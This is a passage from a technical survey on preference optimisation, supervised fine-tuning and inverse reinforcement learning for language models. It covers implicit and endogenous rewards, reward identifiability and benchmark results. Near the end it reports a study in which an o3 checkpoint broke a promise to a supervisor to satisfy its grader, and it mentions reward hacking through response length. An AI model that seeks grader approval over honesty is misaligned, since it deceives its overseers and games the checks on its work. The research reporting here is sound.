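This average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy moves. In the example, it ends at (0.811 − 1.386 + 0 − 0.693)/4 = −0.317. Developers often produce the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, the preferred responses are typical output of the reference, and their average implicit reward must fall.

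The experiments fit this account. With supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the Pythia model's implicit rewards for both preferred and rejected responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards for preferred responses stayed above zero.

Some of this decline is harmless. Suppose labelers in the example compare every pair of responses equally often. BB wins 39% of its comparisons, and most of those wins are against AB. BB is therefore sometimes the preferred response, but an optimal policy should still produce it less often than the reference does. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate is higher than the current model implies, and lowers it when the true win rate is lower.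 At the start of training, the model implies that every response wins half the time, so the probabilities of AA and BA rise while those of BB and AB fall.

However, the identity constrains only an average over the reference model's output, and a particular dataset may look different. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) trained models on estimated values of reasoning steps instead of comparisons, and the implicit rewards of its chosen responses rose steadily. More importantly, the identity doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. In the example it goes to AA, the best response, but a real model can move it to text that no labeler has seen. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues warn that DPO may lower the probability of all its data in favour of extrapolated responses.

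Later work found that this does happen. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero, which is far more than a modest fall in an average. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observed the decline on test data as well as training data, so it isn't limited to memorised examples. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces it partly to the logarithm in the loss, which makes changes to the rejected response's probability affect the loss more. Its experiments confirm that probability shifts towards responses outside the data.

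*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports the most worrying case. Training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests could move probability from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning, leaving the model less safe than before. This happened when the network represented the preferred and rejected responses similarly, so that lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented the failure. The failure comes from the shared parameters of a real network, which the soft-Q account of falling likelihoods doesn't cover, because each response has its own probability in the tree used for the derivation.

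## Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

DPO recovers a reward from a policy trained on comparisons. The same algebra works for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a policy on example responses and is where the IRL interpretation is most literal. The people who write the examples act in the environment itself, choosing one token after another, and each choice limits what they can write next. So the main objection to calling reward modelling IRL, that labelers only judge finished texts, doesn't apply to SFT.

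### From the inverse soft-Q objective to the SFT loss

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) proves that, with no discount and no extra penalty on the reward, SFT has the same objective as IQ-Learn, which searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. The proof uses the entropy convention with β = 1, but is just as short in the KL convention.

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations do well compared with the best that any policy could do:

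L(r) = E_demo[Σ_t r(s_t,a_t)] − E[V*(x)]

The first term is the average return of the demonstrations. Subtracting the second term, the soft value of the prompt, keeps the learner from improving the objective just by raising every reward.

1. Replace the reward with a soft Q-function, using r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s'). For one demonstration, the objective becomes Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) − V(x).
2. Add and subtract V(s_t) at every token. The sum splits into Σ_t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) and Σ_t (V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})).
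3. The second sum telescopes to V(x), because the soft value is zero at the end, and this cancels the −V(x) from step 1.
4. What remains is a sum of advantages, and each advantage is β times a log-ratio.

The result is

L = β E_demo[log π_Q(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where π_Q is the optimal policy for Q. The reference is fixed, so maximising L means making the demonstrations as probable as possible under π_Q, which is what SFT does.

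In the four-response example, suppose demonstrators write AA, AB, BA and BB in the ratio 9:1:4:2. Under the true rewards, their average return is 1.669 and the best achievable score is 1.386, so L = 0.283. SFT reaches an average log-probability of −1.103, compared with −1.386 for the reference, again a difference of 0.283.

Li, Vu and colleagues remove one term by assuming that the policy already matches the demonstrators. The derivation above doesn't need this assumption because it starts from the soft value of the prompt.

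The equivalence also removes the need to sum over every possible response, because a next-token model's probabilities for whole responses already add up to 1.

But the result is little more than a change of variables, and it would hold even for SFT on random strings. The reward describes what the demonstrators wanted only if they chose responses in the way that maximum-entropy IRL assumes.

Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the inferred reward is at most 1/μ times the policy's error, where μ measures how strongly a regulariser curves the objective around its optimal reward. They take this to mean that the reward is at least as stable as the policy. The equivalence with SFT doesn't require this regulariser, but the bound does, because it becomes infinite as μ goes to zero.

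### A reward inside a pretrained model

Pretraining uses the same next-token loss as SFT. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, conclude that every model trained this way already contains a reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward and compute it from the logits, without further training:

r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s'), where V̂(s') = α log Σ_a' exp(Q̂(s',a')/α)

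Q̂(s,a) is the model's logit for token a, and α is a temperature. The reward for a token is thus its logit minus the soft value of the next state, in the entropy convention. Added up over a response, the soft values telescope and leave

r̂(y) = α log π̂(y|x) + V̂(x)

where π̂ is the model. V̂(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so ranking complete answers by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by probability. Li, Xu and colleagues note the consequence that a response which occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

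Their theory assumes that the training text comes from an expert who is optimal, with some randomness, for an unknown true reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, state the condition as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Let ε be the largest error in any of the model's log-probabilities, over all texts and tokens, and H the response length. The endogenous reward then predicts the probability that the expert prefers one response to another with an error of at most αHε/2. For 1,000 tokens, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Since ε is a maximum over all texts, it also includes errors on strange texts that the model never saw in training, which may be large.

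A second theorem supports the claim that reinforcement learning on this reward improves the model. If each token can earn a reward of up to 1, the gap between the expert and the base model is at most on the order of H²ε, and training the model on its own endogenous reward reduces this bound to the order of Hε. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the bounds to errors that compound when a model imitates token by token.

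Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give reason to doubt that imitation must scale so badly. They count the demonstrations needed rather than fixing the error per token. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same state, and one policy covers all steps, training with the SFT loss gives an error that grows linearly with length. The error need not grow with length at all if the total reward has a fixed range, as when a single score arrives at the end. Li, Xu and colleagues assume a randomising demonstrator, for which quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Even then, the same loss achieves linear growth if, roughly speaking, it is possible to recover from a bad action.

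A simpler explanation for the smaller bound is that the theorem's training step maximises r̂ with no penalty. Since r̂ ranks answers by probability, the new policy always gives the base model's most probable answer. In the four-response example, a perfect copy of the demonstrators scores 1.669 on average, while always answering AA scores 2.197. This beats the demonstrators because the theory treats the variety in their answers as noise around a best answer. If the training step included the entropy bonus used to define r̂, the base model would already be optimal and training would not change it.

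### What the endogenous reward achieved

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses. The reward computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four explicitly trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method of prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward's high average comes mainly from chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%). It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, not far above guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through preference training, so its logits already reflected comparisons, and the result can't show what pretraining alone provides.

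They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In their printed example, the base model produces nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. This fits the account that training moves the model towards its most probable answer. With α = 1 and a KL penalty relative to the base model with coefficient 0.01, the optimal policy is proportional to π̂^101, which puts almost all its probability on that answer. Pan and colleagues add a general warning that some reported gains from rewarding a model's confidence may come from benchmark problems in its training data.

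Probability is a poor reward for open-ended answers, since every added token lowers it. When Li, Vu and colleagues trained four models on the raw log-probabilities of their SFT versions, the results lost to plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. They fixed this by subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through SFT:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

The four models trained on this reward won 57% to 67% of comparisons with their SFT versions on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half a win. The data were 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, whose demonstrations come largely from language models. The reward favours whatever became more probable in the second half of SFT, so training on it moves the model further in the direction SFT was already taking it. This can be useful even if the reward is not a better estimate of what the demonstrators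 wanted.

### Near-optimal web text

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so calling web text near-optimal is informative only if the reward measures something people care about, such as truth or usefulness to a reader.

Frequency is often a poor guide to quality on the web. If a popular misconception appears a thousand times for every correction, a model that has learned the data well gives the misconception an endogenous reward higher than the correction's by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a model trained on its own reward may amplify biases and reinforce falsehoods that fit its learned patterns.

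Web text also comes from many writers with different aims. If half of them always write AA and the other half always write BB, the inferred reward is equally high for both responses, which is not what any of the writers wants. A prompt can narrow down whose standards apply. In one test by Li, Xu and colleagues, the endogenous reward was 76.9% accurate on academic preferences with a system prompt for academic readers, but 30.4% accurate on the same data with a prompt for entertainment. The model seems to contain many sets of standards, and the prompt selects among them.

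The assumption is more plausible for SFT data than for pretraining data, since developers ask people, or stronger models, for good answers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes pretraining data as less optimal and less representative of the behaviour developers want.

### Where inverse reinforcement learning can differ from SFT

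Since the objectives coincide, an IRL method can only beat SFT by departing from the conditions of the proof or by using extra information. Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, penalised large rewards. Their loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(a|s) + λ(log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²

The first term is the SFT loss, which is all that remains when λ = 0. The bracket is the implicit reward in the entropy convention, up to scale. Because log π(a|s) + V(s) is the token's logit, the penalty pulls that logit towards the soft value of the next state. The SFT loss does not connect the level of the logits at one token with their level at the next.

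They fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarisation, translation and grade-school mathematics. Compared with SFT, the method gave small gains in task performance and clearly more varied output. On small subsets of a news-summarisation dataset, SFT got worse as training went on, while the penalised version didn't. Regularisers usually have this benefit, and this one needs no samples from the model.

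The other common departure is to use the model's own samples. The SFT loss covers only states that demonstrators reached, so a model that makes an unusual mistake has had little training on how to continue from it. But when Wulfmeier and colleagues added samples, variety increased while accuracy on the mathematics task barely improved. They point out that a model that can only append tokens cannot undo a mistake, so it has less to learn from seeing one.

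Adding samples from the model can leave the average training signal unchanged. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each demonstration as preferred to a response that the model wrote itself. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT. The extra term is the average gradient of log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Samples can change the average gradient only if the loss is nonlinear or the reward cannot represent everything the policy can.

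Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether their inferred rewards tracked quality. Across sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the rank correlation between inferred reward and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, was 0.64. For rewards extracted from an SFT model, it was −0.05. On the mathematics task, the correlations were 0.17 and −0.02, respectively. The test compares responses to different prompts, where the V̂(x) term doesn't cancel, so an SFT model's endogenous reward could rank the answers to each prompt well and still show a correlation near zero.

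### A small reward fitted to demonstrations

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward much more tightly. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. PARED trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses. The reward is the log of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. PARED then uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to increase this reward, and retrains the classifier on new responses as the policy changes.

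The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model on 800 held-out cases. The "direct reward" baseline maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and DPO treated each demonstration as preferred to a response from the model.

| Method | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the SFT model |
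|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best as a second step after SFT, though its 95% interval (83.0–88.2%) overlaps DPO's (78.9–84.7%). With only 500 demonstrations, PARED after SFT reached 65.5%, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone. For Gemma 3 4B, the direct reward did best instead, at 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED after SFT and 50.1% for SFT alone. On UltraFeedback, a different set of prompts, the Qwen model did better when PARED started from the original model (71.7%) than when it followed SFT (66.6%).

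Refitting the classifier mattered because the first classifier gave credit for length, which the policy exploited. Demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but when Wiliński and colleagues froze the classifier after SFT, responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Freezing the classifier but dropping its length feature worked almost as well as refitting, with a win rate of 83.7%.

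PARED improved on SFT in these tests, but the source of the gain is unclear. Gemma 3 27B supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the reward reflected a larger model's judgement as well as the demonstrations. Closer imitation can't explain the gain, because PARED moved the responses further from the demonstrations in feature space after SFT, even though its win rate rose. Despite the paper's title, language models wrote the demonstrations, GPT-5.1 for the main experiment and DeepSeek-V3.2 for UltraFeedback. The experiment therefore shows that a reward fitted to demonstrations can be useful for training, but we can't infer anything about people from it.

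### SFT and DPO in one framework

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* derives SFT and DPO from the same implicit reward. It starts from the problem of finding a policy that matches the demonstrators' distribution of states and actions while staying close to a reference policy. Substituting the closed form for the optimal policy reduces this problem to a search over pairs of a reward and its optimal policy. SFT moves through these pairs in the average direction of the demonstrations, and DPO in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

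The paper obtains SFT by measuring the mismatch with total variation distance; other measures give different losses. This step requires rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, but nothing in SFT keeps them in that range. It is safer to describe SFT as the case with no regulariser on the reward, as Li, Vu and colleagues do.

In this framework, the reference policy affects the gradient in DPO but not in SFT. In the SFT objective, log π_ref is a separate term that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, whereas in DPO it is inside the σ function and affects the size of every step. SFT therefore has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and with enough data and capacity it would end at the demonstrators' distribution wherever it started.

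*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* proposes a lower SFT learning rate as a substitute for the missing penalty. Cutting the rate for Mistral 7B from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. A smaller cut for Llama 3 8B raised it from 17.3% to 19.4%. A squared-penalty loss similar to that of Wulfmeier and colleagues made the SFT models slightly worse, but after DPO they reached 23.1% (Mistral) and 20.1% (Llama). A lower learning rate can help for many reasons, so the squared-penalty result is better evidence that the missing penalty matters, though the gains are small.

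### What comparisons add

Bad responses and good responses that nobody wrote are both absent from demonstration data, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. In a comparison, a labeller marks a specific response as worse, often one that the model produced. Pairing demonstrations with model samples, as SPIN does, gives data in the same format, but it assumes the demonstration is always better and adds no new judgements.

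Comparisons can also separate how good a response is from how readily people write it. Suppose BB is a stock phrase, and demonstrators write it eight times as often as its reward alone would suggest. They then produce AA, AB, BA and BB in the ratio 9 to 1 to 4 to 16, so SFT assigns BB the highest reward. Labelers who compare AA with BB by the same rewards as before still pick AA nine times in eleven.

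## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

Even if labelers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and made enough comparisons to establish the exact choice probability for every pair of responses to each prompt, the data would not determine the reward. They would show how much better one complete response is than another, but not how much each token contributed.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

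Comparisons determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, given a value for α, the labelers' consistency. In the example, three differences that link the four responses determine all four rewards up to a shared additive constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

These constants don't affect training, but they matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, a rule that keeps every answer scoring above 2 for later training depends on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

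*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that labelers' mistakes make the size of a reward gap measurable. A labeler who never erred would always rank AA above BA, BA above BB, and BB above AB. Exponentiated rewards of 100, 1, 3 and 2 for AA, AB, BA and BB would fit those choices as well as 9, 1, 4 and 2, but the optimal policy at β = 1 would then answer AA 94% of the time instead of 56%. Errorless labelers could still reveal the relative sizes of the gaps by choosing between gambles. For instance, under the true rewards, a coin toss between AA and BB is worth 1.445 on average, slightly more than the 1.386 of a certain BA.

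### Why the split over tokens is free

Take two token rewards, r and r′, that give every response to a prompt the same total, except perhaps for a constant c. Let D(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens that lead from the prompt to state s. Each state in the tree has exactly one history, so D(s) is a single number. Adding a token adds one term to the sum, which means that

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = D(s′) − D(s)

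This is potential shaping. D is zero at the prompt and c at the end of every response. Subtracting c from D everywhere doesn't change the differences between its values, and it gives a potential Φ that is zero at the end of every response, as the usual definition requires.

Conversely, shaping with such a potential does not change the labelers' choices, because it shifts the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(x). Comparisons of whole responses therefore determine the reward up to exactly these shaping transformations. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for general environments, including those where different paths can reach the same state. In their setting, people also compare trajectories with different starting points, so shaping must shift the total reward by the same constant for every starting point.

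The example has six token rewards and three unfinished states (the prompt, A and B). Comparisons fix three gaps, which leaves three free numbers, one potential for each unfinished state. Cao and colleagues get the same count for someone who observes a policy instead of comparisons. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply one number fewer than the state has rewards. So in a tree, an observer who knows β, the reference and the optimal policy learns as much about the token reward as someone who sees every comparison.

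Shaping lowers Q*(s,a) and V*(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves each token's advantage unchanged. Unlimited comparisons determine every token's advantage for a given β and reference policy, but not its reward or soft Q-value.

### Stopping after one token

The table gives three ways to divide the rewards in the four-response example. One assigns all the reward at the end, one uses the log-ratios of the optimal policy, and one moves a point of reward from the first token to the second after A and from the second to the first after B.

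| Token | Paid at the end | Log-ratio | Moved by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 0.223 | −1 |
| B first | 0 | −0.288 | 1 |
| A after A | 2.197 | 0.588 | 3.197 |
| B after A | 0 | −1.609 | 1 |
| A after B | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.386 |
| B after B | 0.693 | −0.405 | −0.307 |

All three rewards predict the same choices between finished responses and have the same optimal policy. They lead to different policies if the developer cuts generation off after one token and trains a new policy on the reward earned so far, with β = 1. Under the reward paid at the end, both tokens earn nothing and the policy stays at 50% for each. Under the log-ratio reward, A earns 0.223 and B earns −0.288, so the policy picks A 62.5% of the time. Under the reward with the moved point, it picks A 12% of the time.

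The two rewards give different optimal policies under the cut-off because it changes where episodes end. Shaping preserves the optimal policy only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The potential that turns the end-of-episode reward into the log-ratio reward is V*, which isn't zero after A or B. A developer who trains with a tighter length limit than the labelers saw, or who uses token rewards to score half-written answers, is relying on a division of reward among tokens that the comparisons did not determine.

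### What a second environment adds

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies of ordinary reinforcement learning whatever the environment's dynamics. Cao and colleagues answer the reverse question for policies with an entropy bonus: which rewards could have produced a given policy? In the KL convention, without discounting, their answer is

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′)

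Here V can be any function of the state that is zero at the end, and it is the soft value. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and no other rewards fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers preferences from people's decisions.

A policy mixes the reward for an action with the value of the state it leads to, but a second environment can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or dynamics, and the environments differ enough, their policies determine the reward up to a single constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for when this fails: the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it in one environment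 can produce the same new reward as shaping it in the other.

Observing the optimal policy under a second discount factor would narrow down the reward considerably in the example. If the second token's reward counted for half, the policy would start with A 56% of the time under the reward given at the end, 62.5% under the log-ratio reward, and 32% with the moved point, so an observer could tell the three apart. The observer still couldn't detect a constant added to the rewards of both first tokens, or another added to those of all the second tokens, because neither affects a decision. Cao and colleagues use the same argument to show that an agent's behaviour can fix the reward up to one constant only if the agent can return to its starting state, which is impossible in a tree of text.

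None of this helps much with ordinary preference data, which contain no second discount factor. It is more practical to have people compare trajectory fragments. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons between all possible fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible step. The theorem assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward accumulated within it and ignore the reward likely to follow.

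### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

An undetermined reward is a problem for a particular use only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in that use. Skalse and colleagues make this their general test of whether the ambiguity in a source of data matters. For whole-response comparisons, the test gives the following results.

| Use of the reward | What it depends on | Do the comparisons settle it? |
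|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to a prompt | Their order | Yes |
| Training on full responses with a KL penalty | The gaps relative to β | Yes, once someone sets the scale |
| Comparing answers to different prompts | Each prompt's constant | No |
| Scoring unfinished text | The split over tokens | No |
| Training with a discount factor below 1 | The split over tokens | No |

Standard RLHF is in the second row, so it can work without anyone knowing the true token reward. The guarantee covers only the environment in which people gave their judgements. Skalse and colleagues also show that when actions have random results and the reward may depend on the result, a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be almost arbitrary under another. This failure doesn't arise in plain text generation, because each token leads to only one possible next state.

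### A reward for every policy

The formula from Cao and colleagues gives a reward for any policy that assigns every token nonzero probability, as a softmax over finite logits always does. This is why Rafailov and colleagues can call every language model an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, and why the statement is uninformative. For example, a policy that answers AB 97% of the time and each other response 1% of the time is optimal at β = 1 for a reward that is 4.57 higher for AB than for each other response.

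We therefore can't infer from the statement what a model internally pursues, or whether it represents a goal at all. Rafailov and colleagues say that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. A claim that a model is optimal has content only if the reward is specified independently of the policy. For example, "This model is nearly optimal for the fitted reward at β = 0.1" could be false, and someone could check it by comparing the model's log-ratios with differences in the fitted reward.

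Setting V to zero everywhere gives the log-ratio reward, which explains particularly little about behaviour. It rewards the policy for each token it picks more often than the reference does. Since every soft value is zero, a policy can be optimal for this reward without taking later tokens into account.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found explanations of the same kind in a more general setting. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If the planner is unknown, any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward altogether. Their degenerate explanations include

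- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude the degenerate ones. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the degenerate ones contain little else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of someone's values and biases is likely to be more complex. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in that account also gives a rival of similar complexity, whose reward is the opposite of what the person wants. Observing more environments doesn't help either, because the unknown planner can account for behaviour in all of them. The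 theorem of Cao and colleagues avoids this problem only because it assumes the planner is known.

The sign problem has a counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model. A labeler with α = 1 and reward r makes the same choices as one with α = −1 and reward −r. The second labeler dislikes AA most and usually picks the option they like less. Everyone rightly rejects this second reading, but they do so by assuming that α is positive.

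The complexity argument shows that part of any inferred reward comes from an assumption about how people choose, and behaviour alone can't supply that part. The argument is partly informal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. It also doesn't show that inferring preferences is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share the extra assumptions required.

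### Telling two goals apart by experiment

The same ambiguity affects attempts to work out what a trained model is optimising. If the grader used in training always rewards what the developers intend, a model that optimises the grader's score behaves just like one that optimises what the developers intend. Inferring a reward from that behaviour can't show which of the two the model is optimising, however much behaviour is observed.

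Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could only be completed by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

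The experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint break the promise much less often than it originally did, perhaps because they made honesty more salient, but comparing the two copies controls for an effect that they share.

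The documents act as a second environment, where the two candidate goals lead to different actions. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. This behavior is much better evidence about the model than any reward calculated from its ordinary output. It still doesn't single out one goal, because a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

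### Token values from response labels

Some methods are nevertheless presented as learning token values from comparisons of whole responses. They can do so only with an additional assumption.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, train a separate network, Q-RM, to give each token a score Z(s,a). They start from the soft Bellman equation and a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's reward is its average reward per token. They then assume that the optimal policy is almost deterministic, which lets them drop the normalising term of the softmax, and they replace what remains of the state-dependent terms with a constant. The preference probability becomes

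σ(β(average Z of the chosen response − average Z of the rejected one) − constant)

Chen and colleagues prove that, in each state, the optimal policy's logits and the optimal Q-values differ from their respective averages by the same amounts. But the loss doesn't force the network to learn those logits. In the four-response example, one can add 1 to the score of an initial A and subtract 1 from the scores of both tokens that can follow it. Each response's average score stays the same, and so does the loss, but A now looks one point better as a first token. With enough data, DPO rules this out because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in every state, a constraint that the approximation removes.

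The way a pretrained network generalises presumably settles the split in practice. Chen and colleagues list dependence on a strong underlying model as a limitation, and their main reward models start from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used the scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. The "preferred" solutions were those with correct answers, so these comparisons contain no human judgements. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, and REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than PPO.

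| Reward used in training | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO log-ratios | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

The gains over the outcome reward are 5.85 and 4.70 points. Part of the PPO gain may come from the discount factor of 0.9. Under that discount, a reward at the end of a 100-token solution is scaled by about 0.00003 at the first token, which puts an outcome reward at a severe disadvantage. But Q-RM also led with REINFORCE, whose description includes no discount factor, so discounting probably isn't the whole explanation.

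On GSM8K, the outcome model and the DPO model ranked pairs of complete solutions more accurately than Q-RM did, but policies trained with them performed worse. This makes sense if Q-RM's advantage comes from how it divides the reward, because ranking accuracy depends only on a score for each whole response. Even perfect ranking accuracy therefore couldn't show that Q-RM's split is the right one, though the training results show that it is useful on these tasks.

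*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts its assumption into the choice model. Its method, TBPO, assumes that a preference for one response also implies a preference at each step, so the winner's first token beats the loser's first token, the second beats the second, and so on. Each step has its own Bradley–Terry probability, in which a token's score is its Q-value or advantage under the reference policy. The tokens being compared usually follow different texts, so state values no longer cancel, and the method has to estimate a correction for them.

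This is a new hypothesis about the data, and it generally conflicts with the usual whole-response model. In the comparison of AA with BA, an initial A is worth 1.099 on average if the reference policy finishes the response, and an initial B is worth 1.040, so A wins the first step 51.5% of the time. AA wins the second step 69.2% of the time. TBPO defines the probability that AA wins overall as the product of these, 35.6%. The probability for BA is 14.9%. The two don't sum to 1 because each response can win one step. The whole-response model gives AA a 69.2% chance of winning.

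The method also has a different optimal policy from RLHF. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, minimising their loss recovers the optimum of an objective that scores each token as if the reference policy would write everything after it. "Optimal at every token" therefore means optimal for a policy that improves on the reference one step at a time. In the example, that optimum starts with A 51.5% of the time and answers AA 46% of the time, whereas the RLHF optimum answers AA 56% of the time. In this case it still scores 1.361 on the original objective, close to the maximum of 1.386.

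Across six benchmarks of general ability, a Mistral 7B model trained with the Q-value version of TBPO averaged 60.95, compared with 59.30 for DPO and 59.66 for the best rival method. With Llama 3 8B, the advantage version averaged 70.50, compared with 66.24 for DPO and 67.91 for the best rival. These scores measure the trained models, and would be the same whether or not the inferred token preferences matched anything in the labelers' judgements. Nguyen and colleagues make a fairly modest claim, describing TBPO as a surrogate derived from whole-response preferences.

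### Recovering rewards from trained models

A last group of methods starts from a finished model and tries to recover the reward that trained it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained the models themselves, so they could check the recovered reward against the true one. They used PPO to train Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then fitted a new reward, a linear function of a frozen language model's internal representation, so that non-toxic outputs scored higher than toxic ones by a margin.

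The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. In the body, accuracy at telling toxic from non-toxic sentences is 84.15% for the small model and 88.52% for the larger one. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the small model fell to about 50%, the chance level.

The method makes a large extra assumption, that whoever runs it already knows which property to look for, because it needs pairs sorted into toxic and non-toxic. It can test whether one suspected goal fits, but would not discover an unsuspected one. A natural control would be to fit the same linear function to labelled sentences without using any RLHF-trained model, since a good toxicity classifier might score about as well. The drop to chance after bad training, however, suggests that the trained model's outputs matter.

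Joselowitz and colleagues also encountered this ambiguity when they saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of those for the small model classified sentences about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but some gave large penalties for toxicity and others gave large rewards for its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible readings of what people want. The variety could equally reflect the fitting procedure, since all eight come from one run on one set of labels.

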